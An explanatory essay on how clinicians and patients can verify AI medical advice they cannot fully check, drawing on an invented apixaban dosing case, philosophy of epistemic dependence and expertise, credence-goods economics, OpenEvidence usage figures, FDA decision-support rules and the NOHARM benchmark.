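# Verifying AI medical advice when neither clinician nor patient can fully check the reasoning

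## What does it mean to verify medical advice, and why is checking scarce?

Verifying medical advice means gathering evidence that the advice is correct, or that its source is reliable enough for the intended use. People did this long before computers gave advice. A pharmacist, for example, might telephone the surgery about an odd dose, or a patient might seek a second opinion before an operation. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer medical questions within seconds, in fluent prose, for hundreds of thousands of clinicians and tens of millions of patients. Few of them have time to check the answers properly, and many lack the knowledge. The computation behind an answer is also too large for anyone to follow.

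Most of these systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces answers in ordinary language. It builds an answer by repeatedly computing which fragment of text is likely to come next. A plain LLM doesn't look anything up. When asked for a dose, it answers from patterns stored during training in its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and it can state a wrong dose in the same even tone as a right one. A retrieval-augmented system also searches for documents that seem relevant, such as drug labels or trial reports, and the LLM bases its answer on them, usually with citations. Many LLMs also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. It reads like a doctor's reasoning, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

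### An invented case

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) is treating a woman of 82 who weighs 58 kg. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. The GP enters her age, weight and diagnosis into an AI system and asks what to do. The system recommends apixaban, an anticoagulant. Anticoagulants hinder clotting, which lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding. The system recommends the reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice a day instead of the usual 5 mg, and gives her age and weight as the reason.

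The GP can check the dose in about a minute. Under the drug's label, the prescribing document that regulators approve, a patient with atrial fibrillation should have the reduced dose if they meet any two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a serum creatinine (a blood measure that rises as the kidneys fail) of at least 1.5 mg/dL, or 133 µmol/L. The woman meets the first two, so the advice is right whatever her creatinine is.

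Whether she should take an anticoagulant at all is a harder question. Guidelines strongly favour treatment at her age, but somebody still has to weigh her risk of stroke against her risk of bleeding, and consider how often she falls and what she wants. No document contains the answer for her, and two careful cardiologists could disagree without either making a mistake.

The patient also takes ibuprofen for her knees. She buys it at the supermarket, so it isn't in her medical record, and the GP did not type it in. Taking it with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the apixaban label warns about this type of drug. The AI's advice doesn't mention painkillers, so although every sentence in it is true, a GP who follows it exactly may still put the patient in hospital.

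### Claims, reasoning and source

Verifying the advice in this case can mean checking three things, each of which takes different work. The first is the individual claims, such as that the label has a weight criterion, that the threshold is 60 kg, and that the woman weighs 58 kg. The second is the reasoning that leads from the claims to the recommendation. It can be wrong even when every claim is true, for instance if a system moved from "she has atrial fibrillation" to "she needs an anticoagulant" without considering bleeding. The third is the source, including how often this system has been right on questions like this one, who tested it, and who profits from its answers.

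A *direct check* of medical advice means examining its claims, its inferences and their fit to the patient. An *indirect check* means examining the source's track record, testing, incentives and agreement with independent sources. A GP with only indirect evidence has good reason to believe the advice only because someone or something else has the evidence for it, a position the philosopher John Hardwig called epistemic dependence.

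A direct check can easily overlook whether the advice fits the patient. Suppose the 58 kg in the record dates from two winters ago and the woman now weighs 61 kg. If her creatinine is below the threshold, she meets only one criterion and should have the full dose. The reduced dose would give her less protection against stroke. The AI would have applied the rule correctly to an outdated weight. Comparing the advice with the label would not reveal this, so someone has to weigh her again.

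Omissions are even harder to catch, because checking the advice line by line covers only what it says. To notice the missing ibuprofen, the GP must think to ask about it, out of training or habit. Incompleteness may well be more common than falsehood. In *Promise or Precaution*, a small test of one clinical system, raters called about 88% of searches accurate but scored comprehensiveness lower, at 73%.

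Indirect checks are also limited, because they show how often a system is right but not whether it is right in the case at hand. If a system answered 97 of 100 dosing questions correctly in a good test, the GP has learned something useful about the system but still doesn't know whether its answer for a particular patient is correct. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes this point about many kinds of decisions, using hiring as its main example. An applicant may resemble the people in the data on every recorded feature and still differ in some unrecorded circumstance that matters. The paper concludes that aggregate accuracy alone cannot establish whether the evidence applies to a particular person. The woman with the ibuprofen differs in this way, although everything the system received about her fits a typical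 patient of 82.

### Why the reasoning is hard to see

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. The same argument about bleeding risk may be opaque to the patient and clear to a cardiologist, and it may be clear to the patient a week later, after some reading. An unknown step makes a process opaque only if the step is relevant, and people may disagree about which steps are. Humphreys observes that one reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to matter.

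He also defines a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone who, because of the kind of being they are, could not know all its relevant elements. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. LLMs fit the description at least as well.

AI advice can be opaque for several reasons, which have different remedies. One reason is secrecy. A company may decline to publish what text it trained a model on, how it ranks the documents it retrieves, or how the model did in internal tests. OpenEvidence, an AI app for clinicians that is widely used in the United States, appeals partly because the company says it relies on high-quality medical research. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the app, treats the resulting advantages as conditional on the company's statements about training data being true.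 Disclosure would solve this problem, and for most purposes so would an independent auditor who could see the information and had to keep it confidential.

Lack of skill is another obstacle, and disclosure doesn't remove it. A patient can have the full report of a trial and still be unable to tell whether its participants resembled her. Doctors have the same difficulty outside their own field. The remedy is training or a better-qualified reader, and both take time.

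The computation is also too large for a person to follow. An LLM performs billions of arithmetic operations for roughly each word of its answer. Even if the developer published every parameter and the GP had a doctorate in computer science, the GP could inspect any single multiplication and still not know why the LLM answered 2.5 mg. Researchers can find partial regularities in such systems, but nobody reads the whole computation step by step, as they would a proof.

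The GP can still check the dose against the label's criteria, and 2.5 mg would pass even if the system had picked it at random. Opacity matters more when there is no independent standard to check the answer against, as with the decision to anticoagulate. For that decision, the GP would like to know what the system weighed, and how heavily.

Opaque reasoning may not be a new problem. A post at Crooked Timber (2026) argues that people have long recognised opacity, in Humphreys' sense, in natural, psychological and social processes, and that much of what our own brains do is inaccessible to us even when we can track the inputs and outputs. An experienced doctor who thinks a child "looks ill", for example, often cannot list the signs. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because if opacity alone disqualified advice, it would also disqualify a good deal of clinical judgement. But it does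 not settle whether anyone has the kind of evidence about an AI's judgement that medicine has gathered about doctors' judgement over their careers and through supervision.

Even seeing the whole computation might not be enough. Mukundan and colleagues show that two explanations can fit every observation and still differ about what produced them. For example, the number of recorded cases in an epidemic may reflect many infections of which doctors detect few, or fewer infections of which they detect most. More case counts of the same sort won't show which explanation is right, and neither will a model that fits the counts perfectly, even if anyone can read its steps. Choosing between the explanations requires a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

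### Medical advice before AI

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, such as a coat, from goods a buyer can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality remains expensive to judge even after the purchase. Car repair is the usual example, and medical treatment is another.

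Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, attribute the difficulty to customers not knowing what they need. Afterwards they can see whether the problem has gone away, but if it has, they cannot tell whether they received the right treatment or a needlessly elaborate one. The economist Winand Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives two examples, one of unnecessary treatment and one of an apparently missed problem. A patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix feels just as well afterwards as one whose appendix was diseased. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was sound at the last check-up, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something.

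Preventive treatment is harder to check than either, because the patient has no complaint that could be seen to go away. Suppose the woman takes apixaban for three years and has no stroke. The drug may have prevented one, but quite possibly she would not have had one anyway, since most people with her condition get through any given year without a stroke. If she instead has a stroke in the second month, the advice may still have been the best available, because apixaban lowers the risk without removing it. A good or bad outcome can follow either good or bad advice, so a GP who sees a handful of such cases a year will learn very little from how they turn out. Telling good policies from bad ones requires following large numbers of patients in a well-designed study.

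There is some evidence that patients' ignorance affects the treatment they receive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's probability of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite research in which the frequency of caesarean deliveries responded to the fees that insurers paid. The Swiss comparison is only suggestive, since doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in their willingness to have surgery. But it is what one would expect if people who can check the advice directly receive less unnecessary treatment.

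Societies responded mostly with indirect checks and rules about incentives. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list the Hippocratic oath and its legal counterpart, which guard against too little treatment, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which keeps doctors from profiting from the sale of drugs they prescribe. These institutions give patients grounds to trust the prescriber without making them any better at judging the prescription.

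The company behind an AI system needs revenue. *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence was valued at $12 billion by January 2026. According to the article, the app is free to doctors and shows advertisements, many of them from drug companies, on what the company says is 5% of questions. Advertising beside an answer is a reason to want to know what the system is designed to optimize, though it doesn't prove that the answer is slanted.

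*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) offers some experimental evidence of how useful that knowledge is. The experiment used a credence goods market based on Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, in which experts compete for customers who cannot judge what they need. In one version, the experts acted through an LLM whose objective they chose and customers could see. A customer who sees that the LLM maximises the combined payoff of buyer and seller can expect not to receive too little treatment, because undertreatment always reduces that total. Overcharging remains possible, since it only moves money from one to the other. A later paper, *Three Ceilings* (2026), summarises the result: markets with an AI intermediary did better than purely human ones under transparency rules, but the gains vanished under obfuscation. The market was stylised and involved no patients, but the result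 suggests that checking a system's objective can partly substitute for inspecting the treatment, which customers cannot do, and that secrecy can remove this benefit.

### The arithmetic of checking

By the company's own count, US doctors sent OpenEvidence about 30 million questions and consultations in May 2026, nearly twice as many as six months earlier. Suppose a competent colleague spent five minutes checking each answer. That is enough time to open a cited source, find the passage and compare it with the patient's record, but not to read a trial carefully. Checking that month's answers would take 2.5 million hours. If each doctor worked 160 hours a month, this one product's US answers would occupy about 15,600 doctors full time.

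Five minutes per answer is an assumption, and the number of doctors changes in proportion to it, from about 3,100 at one minute to nearly 47,000 at fifteen.

Doctors could instead check the answers to their own questions, which at first looks more manageable than using a separate corps of checkers. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, counted 703,265 clinicians who used OpenEvidence in June of that year. Divided among them, May's questions come to about 43 each. At five minutes per answer, checking would take each clinician about three and a half hours a month.

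Doctors have to check the advice while a patient is waiting. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes the typical encounter between doctor and patient as lasting only a few minutes. A five-minute check could double the length of the visit and would use up much of the time the doctor hoped to save by asking an AI.

The doctor who asks is also often poorly placed to check the answer. The *JAMA* study covered 952,008 US clinicians and about 271 million questions over two and a half years. *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Clinicians look up what they do not know, so they often seek advice where they are least able to judge it. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for Swiss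 doctors, connects this problem with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of scrutinizing it oneself. The researchers also had too many questions to read themselves, so they used an LLM to sort them by purpose and topic.

Patients also get advice from AI that no clinician may ever see. In a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 US adults, reported by epocrates, one in four said they used AI tools or chatbots for advice on physical or mental health, which corresponds to more than 66 million people. More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health, according to figures from its maker, OpenAI, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey*. Topol notes that no objective data exist on the benefit and harm of patients using AI directly in this way.

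Refusing all unchecked advice would not be safe either. Topol cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. He also cites a trial at fifteen clinics in Nairobi, covering nearly 40,000 patient visits, in which clinicians with an AI consultation tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. A GP who stops using an AI tool falls back on memory, a hurried search or a quick word with a colleague, and checks those no more thoroughly.

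Indirect checks take far less work per answer, because one sound test of a system serves everyone who uses it. But they are also scarce for treatment questions, which make up about a third of what doctors ask OpenEvidence, against 13.9% for diagnosis. According to the French-language commentary, most published evaluations of such tools deal with diagnosis and examination-style questions, and the tools' reliability when a doctor asks which drug to give, or at what dose, remains largely unknown. The *JAMA* study doesn't fill this gap, because it measured how clinicians used the platform, not whether the answers were right.

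## Can it be rational to rely on advice whose reasoning one cannot check?

Doctors and patients will act on most AI advice without a proper direct check. Philosophers have long asked whether such reliance can be reasonable, usually about laypeople relying on human experts. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be, even when the layperson could not understand the expert's reasons. His argument only partly applies to AI, because it assumes that someone in the chain of advice has the evidence.

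### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig begins with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat consists of premature contractions. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them.

1. Nobody can gather the evidence for everything they need to believe. There is too much of it, and much of it takes years of training to understand.
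2. For many claims, an expert has the evidence because the expert has inquired into the matter at length and systematically.
3. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, for instance what training the expert has had and what inquiries the expert has made.
4. Such reasons make the layperson's belief rational, even if the layperson could not repeat the inquiry, judge its quality or understand its results.
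5. The expert's opinion is less likely to be wrong than one the layperson could form alone. Deferring to the expert is therefore often more rational than thinking for oneself.

Philosophers are most likely to resist the fourth step. Hardwig argues that rejecting it would make most beliefs in any complex society irrational, and that people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence. The fifth step contradicts Immanuel Kant's advice to think for oneself. Hardwig argues that someone who followed that advice on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He applies this to patients, saying that even one who hears conflicting medical opinions should not diagnose herself, whether or not she reads up on the problem first.

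On this account, the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. Learning that a cardiologist has studied the trials of apixaban adds nothing to the evidence from those trials. A chain of people relying on one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. The chain for the 82-year-old woman's dose does, since she relies on her GP, the GP relies on the label, and the regulator's reviewers saw the trial data. The chain for the decision to give her an anticoagulant at all may not. Researchers know what the trials found, but perhaps nobody has weighed those findings against her falls, her kidneys and her wishes. If an AI system recommends treatment, there may be no person who has put together the evidence for that recommendation.

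Hardwig considered knowledge that no single person holds, using the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He suggests that in such cases we might say the team knows the result, though no member does. But a reader who doubted a number in that paper could, in principle, find the physicist who calculated it and ask. Nobody calculated the balance of risks in an LLM's answer in that sense. Hardwig's argument therefore covers AI advice only if evidence that a system is usually right can substitute for a person who has the reasons. Defenders of a view called computational reliabilism think it can.

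### Is this blind trust?

The main objection to Hardwig is that he recommends blind trust. A layperson who cannot judge an expert's reasons may be equally unable to tell an expert from an impostor. Hardwig concedes much of this. He writes that asking good questions exposes only the more obvious quacks, and that a patient who suspects her doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to find out. Hardwig himself later called such trust blind, as Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts*. His 1991 paper describes it first as at least partially blind and then simply as blind. Goldman objects that it is hard to see how blind trust could be rationally justified.

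Hardwig already offers a reply in his 1985 paper. He argues that thinking for oneself doesn't solve the problem, because an untrained person's judgement is usually worse than even a mediocre expert's. A layperson can ask other experts, as when a patient asks her GP which local cardiologist is good. Hardwig admits that this refines and extends her reliance on experts rather than ending it. She can also refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself and needn't care much about motives. Hardwig grants that careful people will still sometimes be deceived.

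This seems a good answer to someone who thinks patients should work everything out for themselves, but it is less useful to someone who must choose between two advisers or judge whether an unfamiliar kind of adviser is any good.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. The novice lacks the experts' reasons, but may still have her own reasons to think one of them has the better case. He lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman meant the list for human experts, and it needs some adjustment for an AI adviser.

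A novice who can follow an expert's arguments can check them directly. If she can't follow them, she can still watch how the debate goes. An expert who rebuts every point while the opponent leaves objections unanswered probably knows more. Goldman treats speed and smoothness as much weaker signs, since a coached witness can have both. In an LLM, they are almost no evidence that an answer is sound, because it produces sound and unsound answers with the same speed and polish. They may even do harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links the display of step-by-step reasoning to users' impression that a system knows more than they do, and to deference. An AI's arguments are useful mainly to a reader who can check them, usually the GP rather than the patient.

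Credentials are weaker evidence of an AI's competence than of a doctor's. A medical degree shows that established doctors were satisfied with a student's methods and grasp of basic facts. It is also some evidence of abilities that nobody examined, because a person who can pass the examinations can usually do many related things. An LLM's examination score is much weaker evidence of such abilities, because the LLM learned in a different way and may have combinations of skills and gaps that are rare in people. The developer may also replace the model next month, and the score would then describe a version no longer in use. An appraisal is more useful if an independent body tested the current version on the kind of question the GP wants to ask, but such appraisals are rare for treatment questions.

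An adviser's interests are among the easier things for a novice to check. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Evidence about interests is also useful for judging AI advice, provided that one looks at the company behind the system and the sources the system uses. An LLM has no salary or reputation to protect, but *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) seems too generous in counting freedom from economic pressure among the attractions of AI advice. The company that builds a system has interests, and it decides what the system is trained to do and where the advertisements go. A system that summarises published research can also pass on the slant of that research's sponsors, even if the system's developer has no stake in the drug.

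Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Novices can check them without knowing the subject, because a question that only experts can answer now may be easy for anyone to answer later. For example, only experts can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether they were right. A novice who sees many such predictions come true can infer that the person making them is an expert without learning any astronomy.

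Medicine offers fewer moments of this kind. A patient can see that a rash has cleared up, but a year without a stroke is only weak evidence that apixaban prevented one. AI has an advantage over most doctors here, because researchers can test a system on thousands of cases with known answers within days and count its mistakes, while GPs sit no such test. Of the five kinds of evidence, track record therefore applies best to AI, provided the test resembles the way the system will be used.

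*Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), a reply in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, describes criteria like Goldman's as ways of extending our trust, not of doing without it. This is a reason not to expect too much from them. Hardwig makes a similar point about asking one expert to rate another. The point applies less to the eclipse, because the novice sees it for herself. But a GP who reads that an AI system got 97% of dosing questions right is trusting whoever wrote the questions, decided on the correct answers and reported the score.

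### When agreement counts

Agreement, the remaining kind of evidence, needs more care because people find it persuasive even when it is worthless. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however reliable the guru is.

He shows why with a little probability. The strength of a source's endorsement is a ratio: how often the source endorses claims of this kind when they are true, divided by how often it endorses them when they are false. Suppose an AI system endorses 90% of correct doses and 10% of incorrect ones. The ratio is 9. A GP who began with even odds that a dose was correct should now be 90% confident. If a second source, Y, agrees with the first source, X, the GP should multiply by a further ratio:

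P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim true) ÷ P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim false)

If Y worked the answer out separately and is as accurate as X, this ratio is also 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 81 to 1, which raises the GP's confidence to about 99%. If Y copies X, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 90%. Y also adds nothing if it agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. If Y agrees with X in 95% of the cases where X is right and 60% of those where X is wrong, the ratio is about 1.6 and the GP's confidence rises only to 93%.

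The test, then, is whether Y would have disagreed if X had been wrong. Goldman describes two ways Y can meet it. Y may have reached the answer entirely independently, like a second eyewitness. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, looked for objections X had not considered, and accepted the claim only after finding that the objections failed.

If the woman asks a chatbot about her dose and her GP confirms it by repeating an answer from a system built on the same model, she has only one opinion, though she will probably think she has two. Even two different models may not be independent, since they can share mistakes. A GP who reads the AI's answer first can still add evidence, but only by checking it in a way that would have exposed an error if there were one.

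### Can an AI be an authority?

Even if the indirect evidence for a system is good, it remains unclear what its user should do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons on the matter rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The main argument for it, which Lange sets out and Zagzebski shares with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if an authority is reliably better than you are, mixing your judgement with the authority's will make the result worse.

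Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system answers yes-or-no treatment questions correctly 95% of the time and a GP 80% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 23, and the AI will be right on about 19 of those. A GP who always follows the AI will be right 95% of the time, while one who overrides it in a random half of their disagreements will be right 87.5% of the time. Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the GP can identify disagreements in which the AI is more likely than the GP to be wrong.

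Sometimes the GP has a reason that the system could not have taken into account, for example if she learns about the ibuprofen and knows that she never typed it in. Lange therefore rejects preemption for AI and proposes a *total evidence* view, on which the system's output is one strong reason among others. On this view, the user should defer unless the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has information that the system plausibly did not consider.

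When none of the four situations arises, the total evidence view and preemption recommend the same thing, but Lange's user has to stay alert for those situations. He hopes this will also keep doctors from losing their skills. How much it helps depends on whether users can recognise the situations. A GP knows what she typed in, so she can fairly easily notice missing facts about the patient, add them and ask again. She will find it much harder to know whether the system has been shown to be reliable on doses for elderly patients. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his requirements, and says that narrow, well-tested tools for reading medical images come closest.

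All this assumes that a machine can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reviews the argument about LLMs in particular. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more than the novice. According to this argument, knowing requires having beliefs, and LLMs have none. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has responded with a different account of deference. He suggests that deferring to an LLM means treating its outputs as indicators of what is true, which is appropriate if they are reliably related to the truth.

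Mizrahi objects that LLMs are "bullshit machines" and that they cannot take responsibility for their output. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without concern for whether it is true. The title of a reply by Hauswald, *Why Shouldn’t There be Reliable “Bullshit Machines”?*, suggests the natural answer to the first objection. Nurses rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. Indifference to truth is a bad sign in a person because people who don't care about it are usually careless, but we have to test an LLM to find out whether it is unreliable.

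The objection about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, base it on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it. Brandom gives the example of a parrot that reliably squawks "red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not asserted this, and nobody can ask it to justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI outputs are like the squawks and give people reasons for belief only when a person vouches for them. That person need not understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed over time that the machine is reliable.

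The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that comparing AI with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Which term applies matters little to a GP with a patient waiting. Hauswald's account requires evidence that the system is reliable, and Sparrow and Flenady's requires a person who has such evidence and will answer for it. The second requirement is more demanding but safer, because it gives someone a reason to keep checking.

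### Is it a double standard to demand transparency?

Some writers call it a double standard to demand transparency of AI, since doctors often cannot explain their own judgements either. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* notes that recent scholarship frequently claims AI models and human reasoners are equally opaque from the outside. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of intensive care, where decisions about whom to admit often involve intuition or implicit bias. It adds that doctors prescribe paracetamol and order MRI scans without fully understanding how either works. In interviews reported in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a researcher called clinicians "black boxes too", and some clinicians agreed.

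An AI system may look more transparent than a doctor. In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny discusses AMIE, a Google research system that writes out its reasoning and links its recommendations to clinical guidelines. In a blinded study with simulated patients, reviewers found that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations were in line with guidelines, depending on the visit, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. Zohny warns that the written reasoning may partly be justification after the fact, as people's explanations often are, and gives more weight to the links to guidelines, which a doctor can look up.

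None of this shows that a doctor and an AI deserve equal trust. Patients rely on paracetamol because trials and decades of use have shown what it does, and each tablet is much like the last. The comparison with paracetamol supports relying on an AI system only if that system has a similar record.

People also have grounds for trusting a doctor who can't explain her reasoning that they lack with a machine, because the doctor is accountable. A patient can ask for an explanation and complain if it is poor, and a regulator can take away her licence. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely accepted view of scientific collaboration in which trust, as opposed to mere reliance, is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Accountability gives a doctor a reason to be careful and to admit when she doesn't know, though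 it doesn't guarantee that she is right.

Patients and colleagues can also judge a doctor's sincerity. They look for signs that she believes what she says, and may notice when she is only saying what the hospital would like. An LLM won't cover up a mistake to save its career, but its even tone leaves readers without these signs, which people use all the time.

Finally, doctors err in familiar ways. They get tired, they are too quick to diagnose a disease they saw recently, and they are less sure outside their speciality and often show it. Lange argues that AI lacks these signs of failure, and that a colleague can often reconstruct what another doctor was thinking because they share a way of reasoning. This may be the most important of the three differences for safety, because hospitals have arranged supervision and second opinions around the mistakes that people make. It is also the most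 likely to shrink, as researchers learn how particular systems fail. It is therefore reasonable for now to ask more of AI than of doctors, but the demand should be for evidence about when a system goes wrong, which would be much more useful than a complete explanation of each answer.

### The clinician as half an expert

A GP using an AI system is both an expert and a novice, whereas Hardwig and Goldman mostly write as though a person were one or the other on a given question. She knows a great deal about atrial fibrillation and can often tell when an answer about it is odd. But she may know hardly more than her patient about the system itself, such as what text it learned from, whether the company changed it last week, or how often it overlooks kidney disease. *Is accuracy enough?*, a paper on AI in clinical neurophysiology, reports a survey in which patients worried that healthcare staff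 might not understand well enough how such systems work.

Medical knowledge gives a GP one way to judge an AI system. Experts assess one another partly by comparing a colleague's answers with their own on matters they know well, which Goldman, borrowing a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls *direct calibration*. A GP can do the same by asking the system about conditions she treats every week. If it does well, she may start to trust it on rare heart conditions too. This inference is sensible with a human colleague, because someone who is careful and well informed about common illnesses is probably careful about rare ones, or at least knows when to refer the patient. The inference is weaker with an LLM. Clinicians also ask many of their questions outside their own field, where they need more help but are less able to calibrate the system.

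The GP's double position also affects the patient, who normally assumes that a doctor recommending a drug has made the inquiry, in Hardwig's sense, or is relying on sources that doctors know how to judge. If the GP passes on an AI's recommendation that she couldn't assess, she is in the layperson's position herself, and the patient is relying on a machine without knowing it. Sparrow and Flenady add that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they had no way to verify. A GP can properly vouch for the reduced dose of apixaban after comparing it with the label. She would need somebody else's evidence about the system to vouch for its judgement on a heart condition she has never treated, and she should tell the patient if she has no such evidence.

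## What errors can a clinician catch?

In most medical uses of AI, the main safeguard is a clinician who reads the advice before acting on it. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 wrote this safeguard into law. It exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, and one condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" of the software's recommendations. But in experiments, clinicians have missed many planted errors and ignored much correct advice. The most common serious fault in AI advice is leaving something out, which a clinician cannot find by checking only what the advice contains.

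### What US law assumes

Software can count as a medical device in the United States, and its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Decision-support software escapes this only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
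2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is meant to let her review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and makers can satisfy the law in other ways. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software uses, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. A clinician should be able to tell from the description whether the data represent patients like hers.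 The output should also identify missing or unexpected data about the patient.

In one FDA example, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the criterion if it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient matches their conditions and reports any expected information missing from the record. In another, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the criterion if clinicians cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. A program for apixaban doses could help the clinician check its advice by showing the label's three conditions beside the patient's age, weight and creatinine, and by warning that the record contained no recent creatinine. It would not warn about the ibuprofen unless its designers had included a question about painkillers bought at a supermarket.

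The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Its examples include an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a program that indicates whether to move a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. The agency is concerned about automation bias, which it says increases when people have no time to consider other information. It describes two resulting kinds of error: errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her to. An error of commission can begin with a system recommending something inappropriate, and an error of omission with it leaving out something it should have recommended.

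In an ordinary appointment, a GP with a few minutes for each patient may have no more time to read a clinical trial than a stroke doctor has in an emergency. In the FDA's examples, every program that meets the fourth criterion has users with enough time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA says some developers may need to test how people use their software, but it does not ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch, which can only be measured by experiment.

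### How often is the advice unsafe?

How well a clinician can review AI advice depends on what tends to be wrong with it. NOHARM, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems), provides detailed evidence about these errors. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and updated it in 2026. They started with electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record. They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered incidental details to keep the patients anonymous. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice.

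Eight LLMs then proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, and three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a good answer should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less meant that it should not. A rating of 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 meant that recommending it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so. An LLM then compared each system's written answer with the ratings. It agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

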